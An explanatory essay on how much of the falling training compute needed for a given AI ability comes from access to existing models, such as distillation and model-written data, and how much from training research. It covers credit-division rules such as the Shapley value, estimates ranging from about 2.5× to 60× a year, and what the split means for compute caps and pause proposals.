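# Whether AI efficiency gains come from access to trained models or from training research

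## What is being attributed, and to what

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights step by step until the model does well on examples. Running the finished model to get an answer or a piece of code is called inference. Both use computing power, or compute. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications.

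The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls every year, by a factor of several on most estimates. People who study the trend have usually credited research on how to train models. Existing models may also contribute, since they now write training data for their successors and do some of the work of model developers. The question is how much of the fall comes from each, which is hard to answer partly because it depends on what the terms include.

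### The compute efficiency gain

Suppose a developer spent 10^24 FLOP last year on a model that scores 60 per cent on some test, and this year another developer reaches 60 per cent with 10^23 FLOP. The compute efficiency gain is the ratio of the two, which is ten. More generally, let C_t(p) be the least training compute that reaches performance p with the methods and data available at time t. The gain between time 0 and time 1 is then

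G(p) = C_0(p) / C_1(p).

Better chips do not enter into it. A chip that performs the same operations faster or more cheaply leaves G where it was.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this measure to image recognition. They calculated how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44. They attributed the gain mainly to changes in network design, such as normalising the signals between layers, adding connections that skip layers, and choosing a better size for the task. They did not list training data generated by older models among the causes.

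Multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain gives effective compute, the amount that the old methods would have needed for the same result. If methods have become ten times more efficient since last year, a run of 10^24 FLOP today matches a run of 10^25 FLOP last year. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and training efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold. They regarded this as the more speculative part of their paper, since it assumes that the efficiency gain on one image task carries over to the largest models of the time.

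The measure counts only the compute used in the final training run. It leaves out failed experiments and the compute that went into any other model whose outputs the developer used. Suppose the second developer trained on answers written by the first developer's model. This is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or output probabilities of another. The measure would still show 10^23 FLOP and a tenfold gain, although the result also depended on a run of 10^24 FLOP. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, leaving out the larger model's compute understates the compute needed to produce the smaller one, and the difference is then counted as software progress. The measure would show the same figures if the second developer had instead saved the same amount of compute by finding a better optimiser, the rule by which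 training adjusts the weights.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

A falling compute requirement can mean catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in training compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the gain in the best attainable ability that better methods produce with a given amount of compute.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show two effects of better methods on a graph of performance against spending. Better methods shift the curve so that the same performance costs less (the access effect) and the same spending buys more performance (the performance effect). Spending is measured in dollars, so the graph also reflects cheaper hardware. "Access" here means being able to afford to train a model of a given standard, not being allowed to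 run somebody else's. If better methods shift the whole curve evenly, one number describes both effects.

Distillation does not fit that picture. Suppose nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Distillation then greatly reduces the compute needed to match the best existing model, but, as the Epoch AI essay observes, it does not let anyone reach a higher ability with the same 10^25 FLOP. Other uses of model outputs may also raise the highest ability reachable with that compute, for instance when a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer trains only on those that a checker accepts. So a gain from access may be entirely catch-up progress or partly frontier progress, depending on how the developer uses the outputs.

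*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mostly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Yet the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This figure also includes improvements particular to one developer or one model, so it is not comparable to the 7.5-fold gain and does not measure the pace of progress at the frontier.

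Frontier progress is also much harder to observe. When an ability first appears, there is no earlier model that used more compute to reach it, so there is nothing to compare the new model with. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up DQN, a 2013 method for learning to play video games, until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo. They think this could easily have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's compute or more, but nobody would pay for the run. There is therefore more evidence about catch-up progress, which is also where an existing model can help most directly.

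### Inference access and training research

Inference access is the ability to run a trained model, which can come through a paid interface or downloaded weights. With a paid interface, the customer sends requests to the developer's computers and gets outputs back. Pilz and colleagues note that the developer stays in control and can charge, watch for misuse and refuse service, and that most interfaces only answer queries, though some let customers partly retrain a model. With downloaded weights, the user runs the model on their own machines and the developer cannot take it back. Pilz and colleagues give Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 as an example.

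The third form is internal deployment, which Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines as the deployment of AI systems within the companies developing them. It may last a few months or for the whole life of a model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, cites GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before the public could use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead define it by the work the model does inside the company, including AI research and generating training data, whether or not outsiders can use the same model. Their definition suits the attribution question better in one respect, because a developer that builds its next model using one it already sells is drawing on inference access just as much as a developer that keeps its best model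 secret.

Access also comes in degrees, and some restrictions would prevent existing models from helping to train new ones. A company can sell answers to the public but turn away rival laboratories, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. Access affects which models to count when measuring efficiency gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models from its data to isolate the relation between ability and the compute of the final training run. That is reasonable for its purpose, though developers often do not disclose whether they distilled a model. But a forecast of how fast followers will catch up should include distilled models as long as followers can run the leaders' models, because they will use them. If access closed, the figure without distillation would become more relevant.

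Training research is work on model architecture, optimisers, the selection and preparation of data, and the training recipe that combines them. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, and the compute they use for these trials is called experiment compute. Small trials can mislead. The Epoch AI essay cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Small trials will also underestimate scale-dependent innovations, which are methods whose efficiency gains grow with the amount of training compute.

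Access to trained models can be an input to training research. For example, a researcher might ask a model to write the code for forty variants of an optimiser, train small networks with each, and find one that halves the compute needed. Training research produced the halving, but it might have taken another year without the model. Gains from access can also depend on training research, since somebody had to work out how to turn a model's outputs into good training data. The two contributions therefore need not add up to the total gain. If finding the optimiser required both the model and the trials, the whole gain can be attributed to each.

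### Three routes from access to efficiency

Access to trained models contributes to efficiency gains most directly through data. A developer can distil a model or train on synthetic data, which is text that a model has written, rewritten or labelled. A paid interface returns text and at most a few of the probabilities behind it, while a developer who holds the weights can train on the full probabilities for every word, which provide a richer signal. According to the Epoch AI essay, developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about, and better data may account for most of the recent progress in software. But better data also includes human experts' work and plain filtering, neither of which requires a very capable model.

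Models also do research work, such as writing and debugging code, running experiments and monitoring training runs. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's disclosure that its research team used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic's disclosure that its staff widely used its Mythos model in the later stages of that model's own development. A tool's uplift is the factor by which it raises the output of researchers or engineers. Uplift contributes to compute efficiency gains only if it leads to better methods sooner, and a team that writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for its experiments to finish.

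A visible model can help people who never copy its outputs by showing that something is possible. Once a laboratory has shown that a model can reason through hard mathematics at length, others know that the effort is worth making and have some idea where to look. This route depends least on inference access because a credible announcement conveys much of the information, though running the model lets others study its behavior and compare their own attempts with it.

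In practice the routes are hard to separate. The Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, within months and at a lower training cost. According to the Epoch AI essay, this is less mysterious if software improves several times a year, and even less so if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. The essay acknowledges that distillation does not fully explain how Chinese developers catch up. The mere existence of o1 may also have helped. The speed of the catch-up is consistent with any mixture of these factors.

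### Why the answer matters

Most proposals to pause AI development target training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that a limit on compute alone would not stop AI capabilities from improving, because data and algorithms would keep getting better. Suppose, for illustration, that training runs are capped at 10^24 FLOP and efficiency improves tenfold each year. After two years, a run at the cap would match a 10^26 FLOP run using the old methods. If the authorities had also banned training research from the start, and that research was the source of the whole gain, a run at the cap would still be equivalent to 10^24 FLOP. But if developers could still get a threefold gain each year by having existing models prepare better data, it would be equivalent to nine times that after two years.

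The draft treaties do try to restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors verify that permitted training runs use only approved methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a similar regime, with a ceiling on training compute, monitoring of chips and limits on research. It would let people keep running existing models, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. If dangerous models were created, inference would need monitoring too, including for use in AI research. But a model that is harmless in itself may still speed up work on its successor, so leaving today's models running may not be safe. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, in which governments could require companies to spend all their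 compute on inference. That would stop training, but a company that used its models to prepare data and code for the next run, rather than to serve customers, would be readier to resume training when the halt ended.

By September 2026 some advocates of a pause wanted the limit to account for this help. Existing models, including those that companies use only internally, already speed up the development of the next ones, so in their view the limit should rest on breakout time, the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones. Their precedent is the nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. They would ask for at least two to three years, and would destroy the weights of the most capable models if necessary. Destroying weights would add much time only if those models contribute a lot to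 developing new ones. In that case, a pause that leaves the models running may have a far shorter breakout time than its designers believe, and copies of weights that are already public would limit what destruction could achieve.

The effect of restricting a model's release also depends on whether efficiency gains come from model access or training research. If other developers catch up mainly by using the best model's outputs, keeping that model private slows them considerably. If they catch up mainly through training research, keeping it private does little unless the developer also keeps its methods secret, and Pilz and colleagues note that methods still spread when employees change companies. In either case the developer can still use the model internally, so restricting release could widen its lead without slowing its own progress.

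Forecasts of self-accelerating research, in which AI systems improve the methods that produce better AI systems, depend on where the efficiency gains come from. Research by models can contribute to such a loop, because a better model may be a better researcher. Distillation alone cannot sustain it for long, because a student model that only imitates its teacher does not improve on the best existing models. If much of the measured gain comes from using a few scale-dependent innovations at ever larger scale, which is likely according to the Epoch AI essay, more research effort by humans or machines would produce less progress than the past trend suggests unless training compute also kept growing.

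## Choosing the counterfactual and the rule for dividing credit

Claiming that inference access produced a third of last year's efficiency gain means comparing last year with a hypothetical one in which developers lacked some or all of the models they used. In that year, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by less. How much less depends on which models developers lacked and what they did instead, so the share due to access is undefined until someone specifies both. Even then, people who agree on every figure can divide the credit differently if research and access make each other more useful.

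### What to take away

The most drastic comparison is with a world that has no trained models, where developers would write all their own code and pay people to write and label examples. Someone drafting rules for a pause needs this comparison to decide whether existing models may keep running while training stops. The comparison is hard to define because even a small program trained to sort good web pages from bad is a trained model. Anyone who means to remove only large language models has to specify which models count as large language models.

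If only the newest models are taken away, developers still have last year's. The loss is then only what the newest models add beyond what last year's would have added, which may be small even if models as a whole contribute a great deal. If the newest models triple the efficiency gain and last year's would have multiplied it by 2.5, withholding the newest reduces the gain by a factor of only 1.2. This figure is relevant to a company considering delaying a release, or a government considering destroying the most capable weights while older ones survive.

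If each developer keeps its own models and loses only its rivals', little changes for the leading laboratory, but a follower that trains on the leader's outputs might lose most of its gain. A single figure for the industry therefore requires deciding how much weight to give each developer. This comparison suits a company deciding whether to sell access to competitors, or a government deciding whether to let foreign laboratories buy it.

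Another counterfactual removes model outputs as training data but keeps coding help, as a contract or regulation that forbids training on outputs would. Here too, the boundary needs to be defined carefully, because code written by a model can generate training data. For example, a researcher might ask a model for a program that generates arithmetic problems with their answers, and then train on the problems.

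All four comparisons also need a length of time. A laboratory that lost its coding models tomorrow would have half-finished projects that depend on them, whereas one that had gone without them for three years would have hired more engineers and bought more data from people. The sudden loss would probably do more harm per month, so an estimate from a short interruption may overstate the effect of a long one.

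The measured gain also depends on which earlier method is used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a series of ever larger transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each uses a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network on each piece of text. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, an older type of network, but stays at a factor of two when measured against transformers without the design. These figures are extrapolations from small experiments, but the point does not depend on their exact size. A share of the total gain therefore means little unless the baseline is stated.

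### Rules for dividing the gain

Suppose that developers with neither training research nor access to trained models would have made no progress over some period, a gain of 1×. With research alone they would have gained 4×, and with access alone 1.5×. With both, they actually gained 12×. How much of the 12× came from access?

Efficiency gains multiply, so a 4× gain followed by a 3× gain makes 12×. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes them a natural way to measure shares.

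One rule is to remove access while keeping research in place. The gain falls from 12× to 4×, a factor of 3, so access's share of the credit is log 3 / log 12, or 44 per cent. Another is to add access before there is any research. The gain rises from 1× to 1.5×, so the share is log 1.5 / log 12, or 16 per cent. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Two inputs have only two orders, so access's share is the average of 44 and 16 per cent, or 30 per cent.

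| Rule | Access | Research | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take each away last | 3×, or 44% | 8×, or 84% | 128% |
| Add each first | 1.5×, or 16% | 4×, or 56% | 72% |
| Shapley value | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The shares differ because the inputs help each other. If they did not, both together would give 4 × 1.5 = 6×, and every rule would give access 23 per cent. The actual gain is 12×, twice as large. Adding access last credits it with all of the extra factor of 2, adding it first credits it with none, and the Shapley value credits it with half. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) describes equal division of joint effects as a general property of the Shapley value.

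Inputs can also overlap. Suppose access alone gave 3× and both together only 6×, perhaps because model-written data and better data filtering fix the same weakness. Access would get 61 per cent of the credit if added first and 23 per cent if added last, so neither rule consistently favours access. Researchers can test which case holds for data and model design by training models with every combination of the two.

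*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists the four properties that single out the Shapley value. The shares add up to the total. An input that never changes the result gets no credit. Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same credit. If two measures of the result are added together, each input's credits add in the same way. These properties are attractive for sharing out a bonus, but the 30 per cent in the example does not predict the effect of any particular decision. If a regulator ended access, 44 per cent of the gain would be lost, while a developer with no research of its own would get 16 per cent of the gain by buying access.

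Access's share also depends on whether the gain is measured in logarithms or plain multiples. In plain multiples, the gain from 1× to 12× is 11, and access gets 73 per cent of it if added last, 5 per cent if added first and 39 per cent by the Shapley value. Logarithms suit compute efficiency better, but a reader who sees only "39 per cent" or "30 per cent" cannot tell which scale was used.

Experiments on AI training often remove changes one at a time, and multiplying the separate losses can overstate the total gain. In the example, removing access reduces efficiency by a factor of 3 and removing research reduces it by a factor of 8. Multiplying the two gives 24×, twice the real gain. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they undid four improvements to small transformers, including the way the network encodes word order and the schedule for the size of training steps. The losses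 from undoing each change separately multiplied to 3.55×, but the loss from undoing all four together was only 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain, since another way of reading their training runs gives 2.7× rather than 1.33×. All four changes are training research, so the result is not direct evidence about access. But a laboratory that has arranged its work around coding models may likewise do worse without them than a laboratory that never had them.

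Growth accounting, which economists use to divide a country's growth among labour, capital and other inputs, works with small changes. It calculates each input's contribution by multiplying the input's growth by its elasticity. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs fixed. If the elasticity of efficiency to model use were 0.2, and model use grew by 10 per cent while efficiency rose by 8 per cent, model use would account for about 2 of the 8 percentage points, or a quarter. When an input affects the output through several routes, one multiplies the elasticities along each route and adds the results. The order in which the inputs are counted hardly matters, because the joint effect of two small changes is much smaller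 than either effect alone.

Elasticities are hard to measure, so growth accountants often use each input's share of spending instead. This is reasonable if an extra dollar spent on any input would buy the same amount of progress. Cunningham and colleagues use spending shares to weight the growth of researchers, experiment compute and inference for research, but they list no available data for the share spent on inference. An elasticity also describes conditions near the present, so it may predict the effect of using models 5 per cent less. It may not predict the effect of ending access altogether, because the elasticity could change with such a large reduction.

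### Image classification as a model of the method

Researchers have already used the Shapley value to divide progress in AI, though not between research and access. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected results from more than a hundred networks on ImageNet, the photograph collection that Hernandez and Brown also used. They fitted an equation that predicts a network's accuracy from its training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication, which stands in for better algorithms. To compare an early network with a later one, they started with the early network's three values and replaced them one at a time with the later network's. The credit each factor gets depends on the order of replacement, so they averaged over all six possible orders.

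In a summary of their work, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu put the contributions at roughly 45 per cent for compute, 45 per cent for algorithms and 10 per cent for data. The shares vary widely depending on which models are compared. Algorithms account for 71 per cent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 but only 25 per cent of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network that used much more compute and data. The shares depend little on how accuracy is measured, changing by less than three percentage points when Erdil and Besiroglu used log-odds.

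These are shares of the accuracy gained, including the gain from more compute. The question about access concerns the gain that remains after setting extra compute aside, so the 45 per cent for algorithms is not the share of training research in compute efficiency. Because the estimate uses the year, it also counts anything that improved over time, apart from compute and the number of images, as better algorithms. If later teams had help from earlier models, that help is included in the 45 per cent. Separating it would require knowing which models each team could run and how it used them.

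In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same method to more than 200 language models. They credited 5 to 40 per cent of the improvement in performance to algorithms and the rest to scaling up models and datasets. The split again depends heavily on which two models are compared. They credited algorithms with about 41 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but about 5 per cent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2 (2019).

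Ho and colleagues warn that developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. They also could not distinguish better data from better use of data. Both problems are likely to be worse when estimating the contribution of access to trained models, because frontier developers now do training research and run models together, and model-written text would appear in such an analysis as better data or better algorithms. Averaging over orders does not solve this, because calculating the Shapley value requires a figure for research without access and another for access without research. If nobody has observed either, the figures must come from an experiment or from the assumptions of a fitted equation.

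### Who gets the credit for the model itself

A deployed model is the product of earlier training research and compute. Some of that research may have used an older model, which was itself the product of earlier research. If we trace credit back to the first models, every gain from access is due to research, compute and the human writing on which those models trained.

There is a good case for crediting the original research. If laboratories had stopped training research three years ago, today's coding models would not exist, and the loss would include all the help those models now give. Counting that help only under "access", and not as part of the value of research, would underestimate the loss.

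On the other hand, nobody can undo the research that produced the model, but people can still decide who may run it. If two laboratories have equally good researchers and only one can use the model, the original research cannot explain the difference between them, because it is the same for both.

In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) separate what a cause adds from what it passes on. If train A runs late and delays train B, which delays train C, one can ask how late C would have been if B had arrived on time, or if B had added no delay beyond the one it inherited from A. Janzing and colleagues regard both as valid but different measures of influence. Taking away a deployed model is like making B run on time, because it also removes everything the model inherited. To find what the follower itself adds,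 one would compare its results with those from simply copying the model's outputs.

They also describe three authors who write a document in turn. A reader who does not know about the earlier authors may credit the last one with every section. Outsiders can make the same mistake about a developer that distils another company's model without disclosing it.

One could try to settle the matter by changing the Shapley value. The ordinary version gives equal weight to every order of the inputs, even if one input causes another. Frye and colleagues propose counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects, which can shift credit towards root causes, or only the reverse orders, which can shift it towards immediate causes. In their test on census data, sex had a relatively small Shapley value in a prediction of income, but it had the largest of any factor when they placed sex, age,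 race and native country ahead of factors such as marital status and occupation.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites evidence that people tend to credit or blame the root cause first. It suggests that counting only the orders that put causes before their effects may be preferable when the order in time is clear, but warns that this makes the results more sensitive to mistakes about what causes what. Here the order in time is clear enough, since developers must build a model before anyone can run it, but it is less clear what should count as a consequence of building it.

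Suppose access to an existing model triples a laboratory's efficiency gain. Counting the original research before access credits the research with the whole factor of 3 if access follows automatically once the model is built. If the owner could have refused access, the same order credits access with the whole factor, because the research contributes nothing to that laboratory until the owner agrees. A developer that uses its own model internally is close to the automatic case, so it makes sense to credit the research that built the model. A rival that buys access or downloads the weights depends on a separate decision to release the model, so crediting access is better if that decision is under review.

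We can also avoid the choice by crediting the links in the chain. *Shapley Flow* (2020) proposes a method for this, in which the credits crossing any boundary between causes and result must add up to the same total. The factor of 3 would then appear on the link from the original research to the model and again on the link from the model to the follower. Both are the same gain, so adding them would count it twice.

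For a decision about the future, it helps to fix a date. The benefit of running models that already exist on that date belongs to access, while the benefit of running later models belongs at least partly to the research that will produce them. If a government bans training research next January but leaves existing models running, laboratories can still use the models they have in January but lose the help of every model they would have built afterwards. This loss may be small over six months, but over five years it could be most of the help that models would have given. An estimate that credited all the lost help to access would then make the ban look much less effective than it was.

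## Measuring the total efficiency gain

Estimating what share of the efficiency gain came from access requires a figure for the whole gain. That figure is hard to get because developers do not retrain the same model every year to find the least compute it needs. Researchers instead infer the gain from released models. For each model, they need a release date, a measure of ability and an estimate of training compute. Developers often keep the compute secret, and many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) stop being useful within a year or two because the best models get nearly everything right.

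Researchers either track the most efficient models that reach a fixed score or fit an equation to many models at once. Central estimates of the total gain range from about 2.5× to 60× a year.

### Following the cheapest models

Researchers can track the least compute needed to reach a given score. They start with the first model that reached the score, then add each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. They plot these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and the slope of the best-fitting straight line gives the yearly gain.

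In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. He drew a separate trend line for every fifth point on the index. The compute needed to reach 20 points fell 8.6-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach 25 points fell 210-fold. The median across all the lines was 16× a year. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was about 60× a year.

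Most of these lines pass through only three to eight models, so one odd model can distort them. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The line at 45 points implies a gain of about 30,000× a year because Grok 3 used more compute than it needed to, not because training methods improved that much in a week.

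To see how much single models mattered, Scher removed each model from a line in turn and redrew the line with the remaining models that used the least compute. At 25 points, where seven models set the line, the gain stayed between about 50× and 320× a year. At 10 points, where only three did, it ranged from 1.15× to about ten million× a year. He also reran the analysis without two models that many people regard as inefficient, Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. The median stayed at 16×, but the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, so the median is the safer figure to quote.

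Errors in the compute estimates tend to inflate the measured efficiency gain. If an estimate is far too low, the model can appear to have reached a score with the least compute and so determine the trend line. An estimate that is far too high matters only if the model was the first to reach the score. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave gains as high as 200× because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models. When he kept only the models with the most reliable compute estimates, the median was 13×.

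### Fitting an equation

The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models from 2012 to 2023 implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 3× a year. They measured performance by how well each model predicted the text in two standard collections, and assumed that software improved at a steady exponential rate. Their 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a gain of between 1.8× and 5.3× a year. A recalculation on updated data, listed in the Epoch AI essay, widened this to between 1.5× and 64×.

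The 3× figure covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length. It is also based on data that end in 2023.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers newer models and measures ability by benchmarks. It puts 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. The scale rests on the assumption that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which rises fastest where the model's ability matches the benchmark's difficulty. Ability is then related to compute by

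C = k log F + b,

where C is ability, F is training compute, k is the amount of ability that extra compute buys, and b is software quality. The logarithm is the natural one.

The value of k comes from families of models that share the same methods and data but differ in size. Three of Meta's LLaMA families, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. Each model's b is then its ability minus k log F. Among the most able models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Reaching the same ability a year later therefore takes less compute by a factor of

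exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is very sensitive to k. The LLaMA 2 family has a k of 0.20 and implies a gain of 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 family has a k of 0.12 and implies 20×. When extra compute buys less ability, the equation has to credit more of the improvement to software. Other choices, applied to much the same data, spread the answers further:

| How the gain is estimated | Gain per year | Range |
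|---|---|---|
| k from LLaMA families, following the most able models | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from LLaMA families, following the models with the highest b | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models, following the most able | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| k from all models, following those with the highest b | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| One regression of ability on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Lines through the cheapest models in ten bands of ability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

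The two lowest figures are probably too low. Newer models have both better software and more compute, so a slope drawn through all models overstates the effect of compute by including some of the gain from software. The regression on compute and date is also unreliable, because the two rise together.

In this equation b is a residual. Cunningham and colleagues compare such estimates to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth not explained by growth in labour and capital. So b includes any help that developers got from existing models. The main analysis leaves out models known to be distilled, but this removes only part of that help. The equation also assumes that k does not change over time. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save more at larger scale, and if so, no single yearly rate holds for models of every size.

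### Objections to the estimates

Laboratories differ in the quality of their software, even in the same year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can bias estimates from an equation in which software depends only on the date. If the laboratories with the best methods also raise the most money and train the largest models, the equation attributes to compute some ability that came from better methods. It therefore overestimates k and underestimates the yearly gain. If the laboratories with the best methods use less compute, perhaps because they cannot buy enough chips, the equation underestimates k and overestimates the yearly gain.

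Anson Ho, the lead researcher on both studies that fit equations, concedes in the Epoch AI essay that this may be a devastating objection to the 3× estimate. He says the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which would turn a halving every eight months into one every six years. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found large differences between laboratories, with developers' own techniques changing the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61. Estimating k within one family of models avoids this bias in k, but leaves only twelve models to estimate it from. The yearly change in b still comes from comparing different laboratories' models.

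Missing data on post-training may bias the estimates upwards. Benchmark scores include the benefits of post-training, but most published compute figures leave out the compute it used. If a model used as much compute in post-training as in pre-training, ignoring the post-training would make it look twice as efficient as it was. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10 per cent to the compute used for the vast majority of the models he studied, which would hardly matter, though he names xAI's Grok 4 as an exception. Developers have published too little for anyone to estimate the trend.

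Reasoning models raise a similar problem. They write out long chains of working before they answer, which uses more inference compute, and the efficiency measure leaves this out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute roughly tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. If the same tradeoff holds in reverse, a model that uses ten times more compute on each answer could match an older one with a tenth to a hundredth of the training compute. This would appear in the measure as an efficiency gain of 10× to 100×.

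Scher replies that learning to reason is a real improvement in method, as the transformer was, and that the cost of running a model is often small. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. This is a good reply to the question of who can afford to build a dangerous model, but a weaker one to the question of how much less total compute developers need for the same work.

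Developers may also train models to do well on benchmarks without making them much better at anything else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this by comparing models' ability on nine recent benchmarks whose results leading laboratories publish with their ability on ten whose results they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, a difference small enough to be chance. With a k of 0.168, however, 0.12 units is equivalent to a factor of about 2 in compute. If newer models had that advantage and those from a year earlier did not, removing it would reduce a measured gain of 6× to about 3×.

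Old models can also look worse than they were. Scher's index gives much weight to tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, and almost nobody trained models for such tasks in 2023. A 2025 model that beats GPT-4 on them with less compute may do so because developers had started training for them. That is still progress for users who want those tasks done, but the compute saving would be smaller on the tasks GPT-4's developers had in mind.

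### Best guesses and a forecast

In the Epoch AI essay of February 2026, Ho's best guess for the total efficiency gain was about 10× a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. His 80 per cent interval ran from 2× to 50×, and he warned that his guess might change from day to day. One comparison he considered was between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Estimating how much compute the older GPT models would have needed to match its score gives a gain of 2× to 5× a year. This estimate relies on one pair of models and one test, but it avoids fitting a trend to a handful of record-setting models.

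Scher's own estimate is 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Tadepalli uses about 2.5×, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. This is a weighted average of four earlier results, with half the weight on an estimate from falling inference prices. That estimate suits his model of AI research but does not directly measure training efficiency. He finds that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty about whether AI research could become self-accelerating than all his other inputs combined.

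The spread also matters for policies that limit training compute. In discussing them, *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for efficiency gains. To hold constant the ability of models trained under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a government would have to lower the ceiling after two years to about 10^23 FLOP if efficiency grew 3× a year, or to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP if it grew 60× a year.

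Scher also made a forecast that could test his estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. He predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80 per cent interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replied with his own forecast of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a gain of nearly 13×, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. A 3× gain would fall inside Scher's interval and just outside Shah's.

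The forecast's date has passed, but ability rankings can't show whether it was right. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page scores the model 144 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The model ranked 10th of 142 at its release and has since fallen to 100th of 242. Many models have overtaken it, but the forecast is about the least compute that any of them used. To score the forecast, someone would need a reliable compute estimate for the candidate that used the least compute, and a score for it comparable with the 2025 index, whose mix of tests Scher expected to change.

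### Before and after capable models

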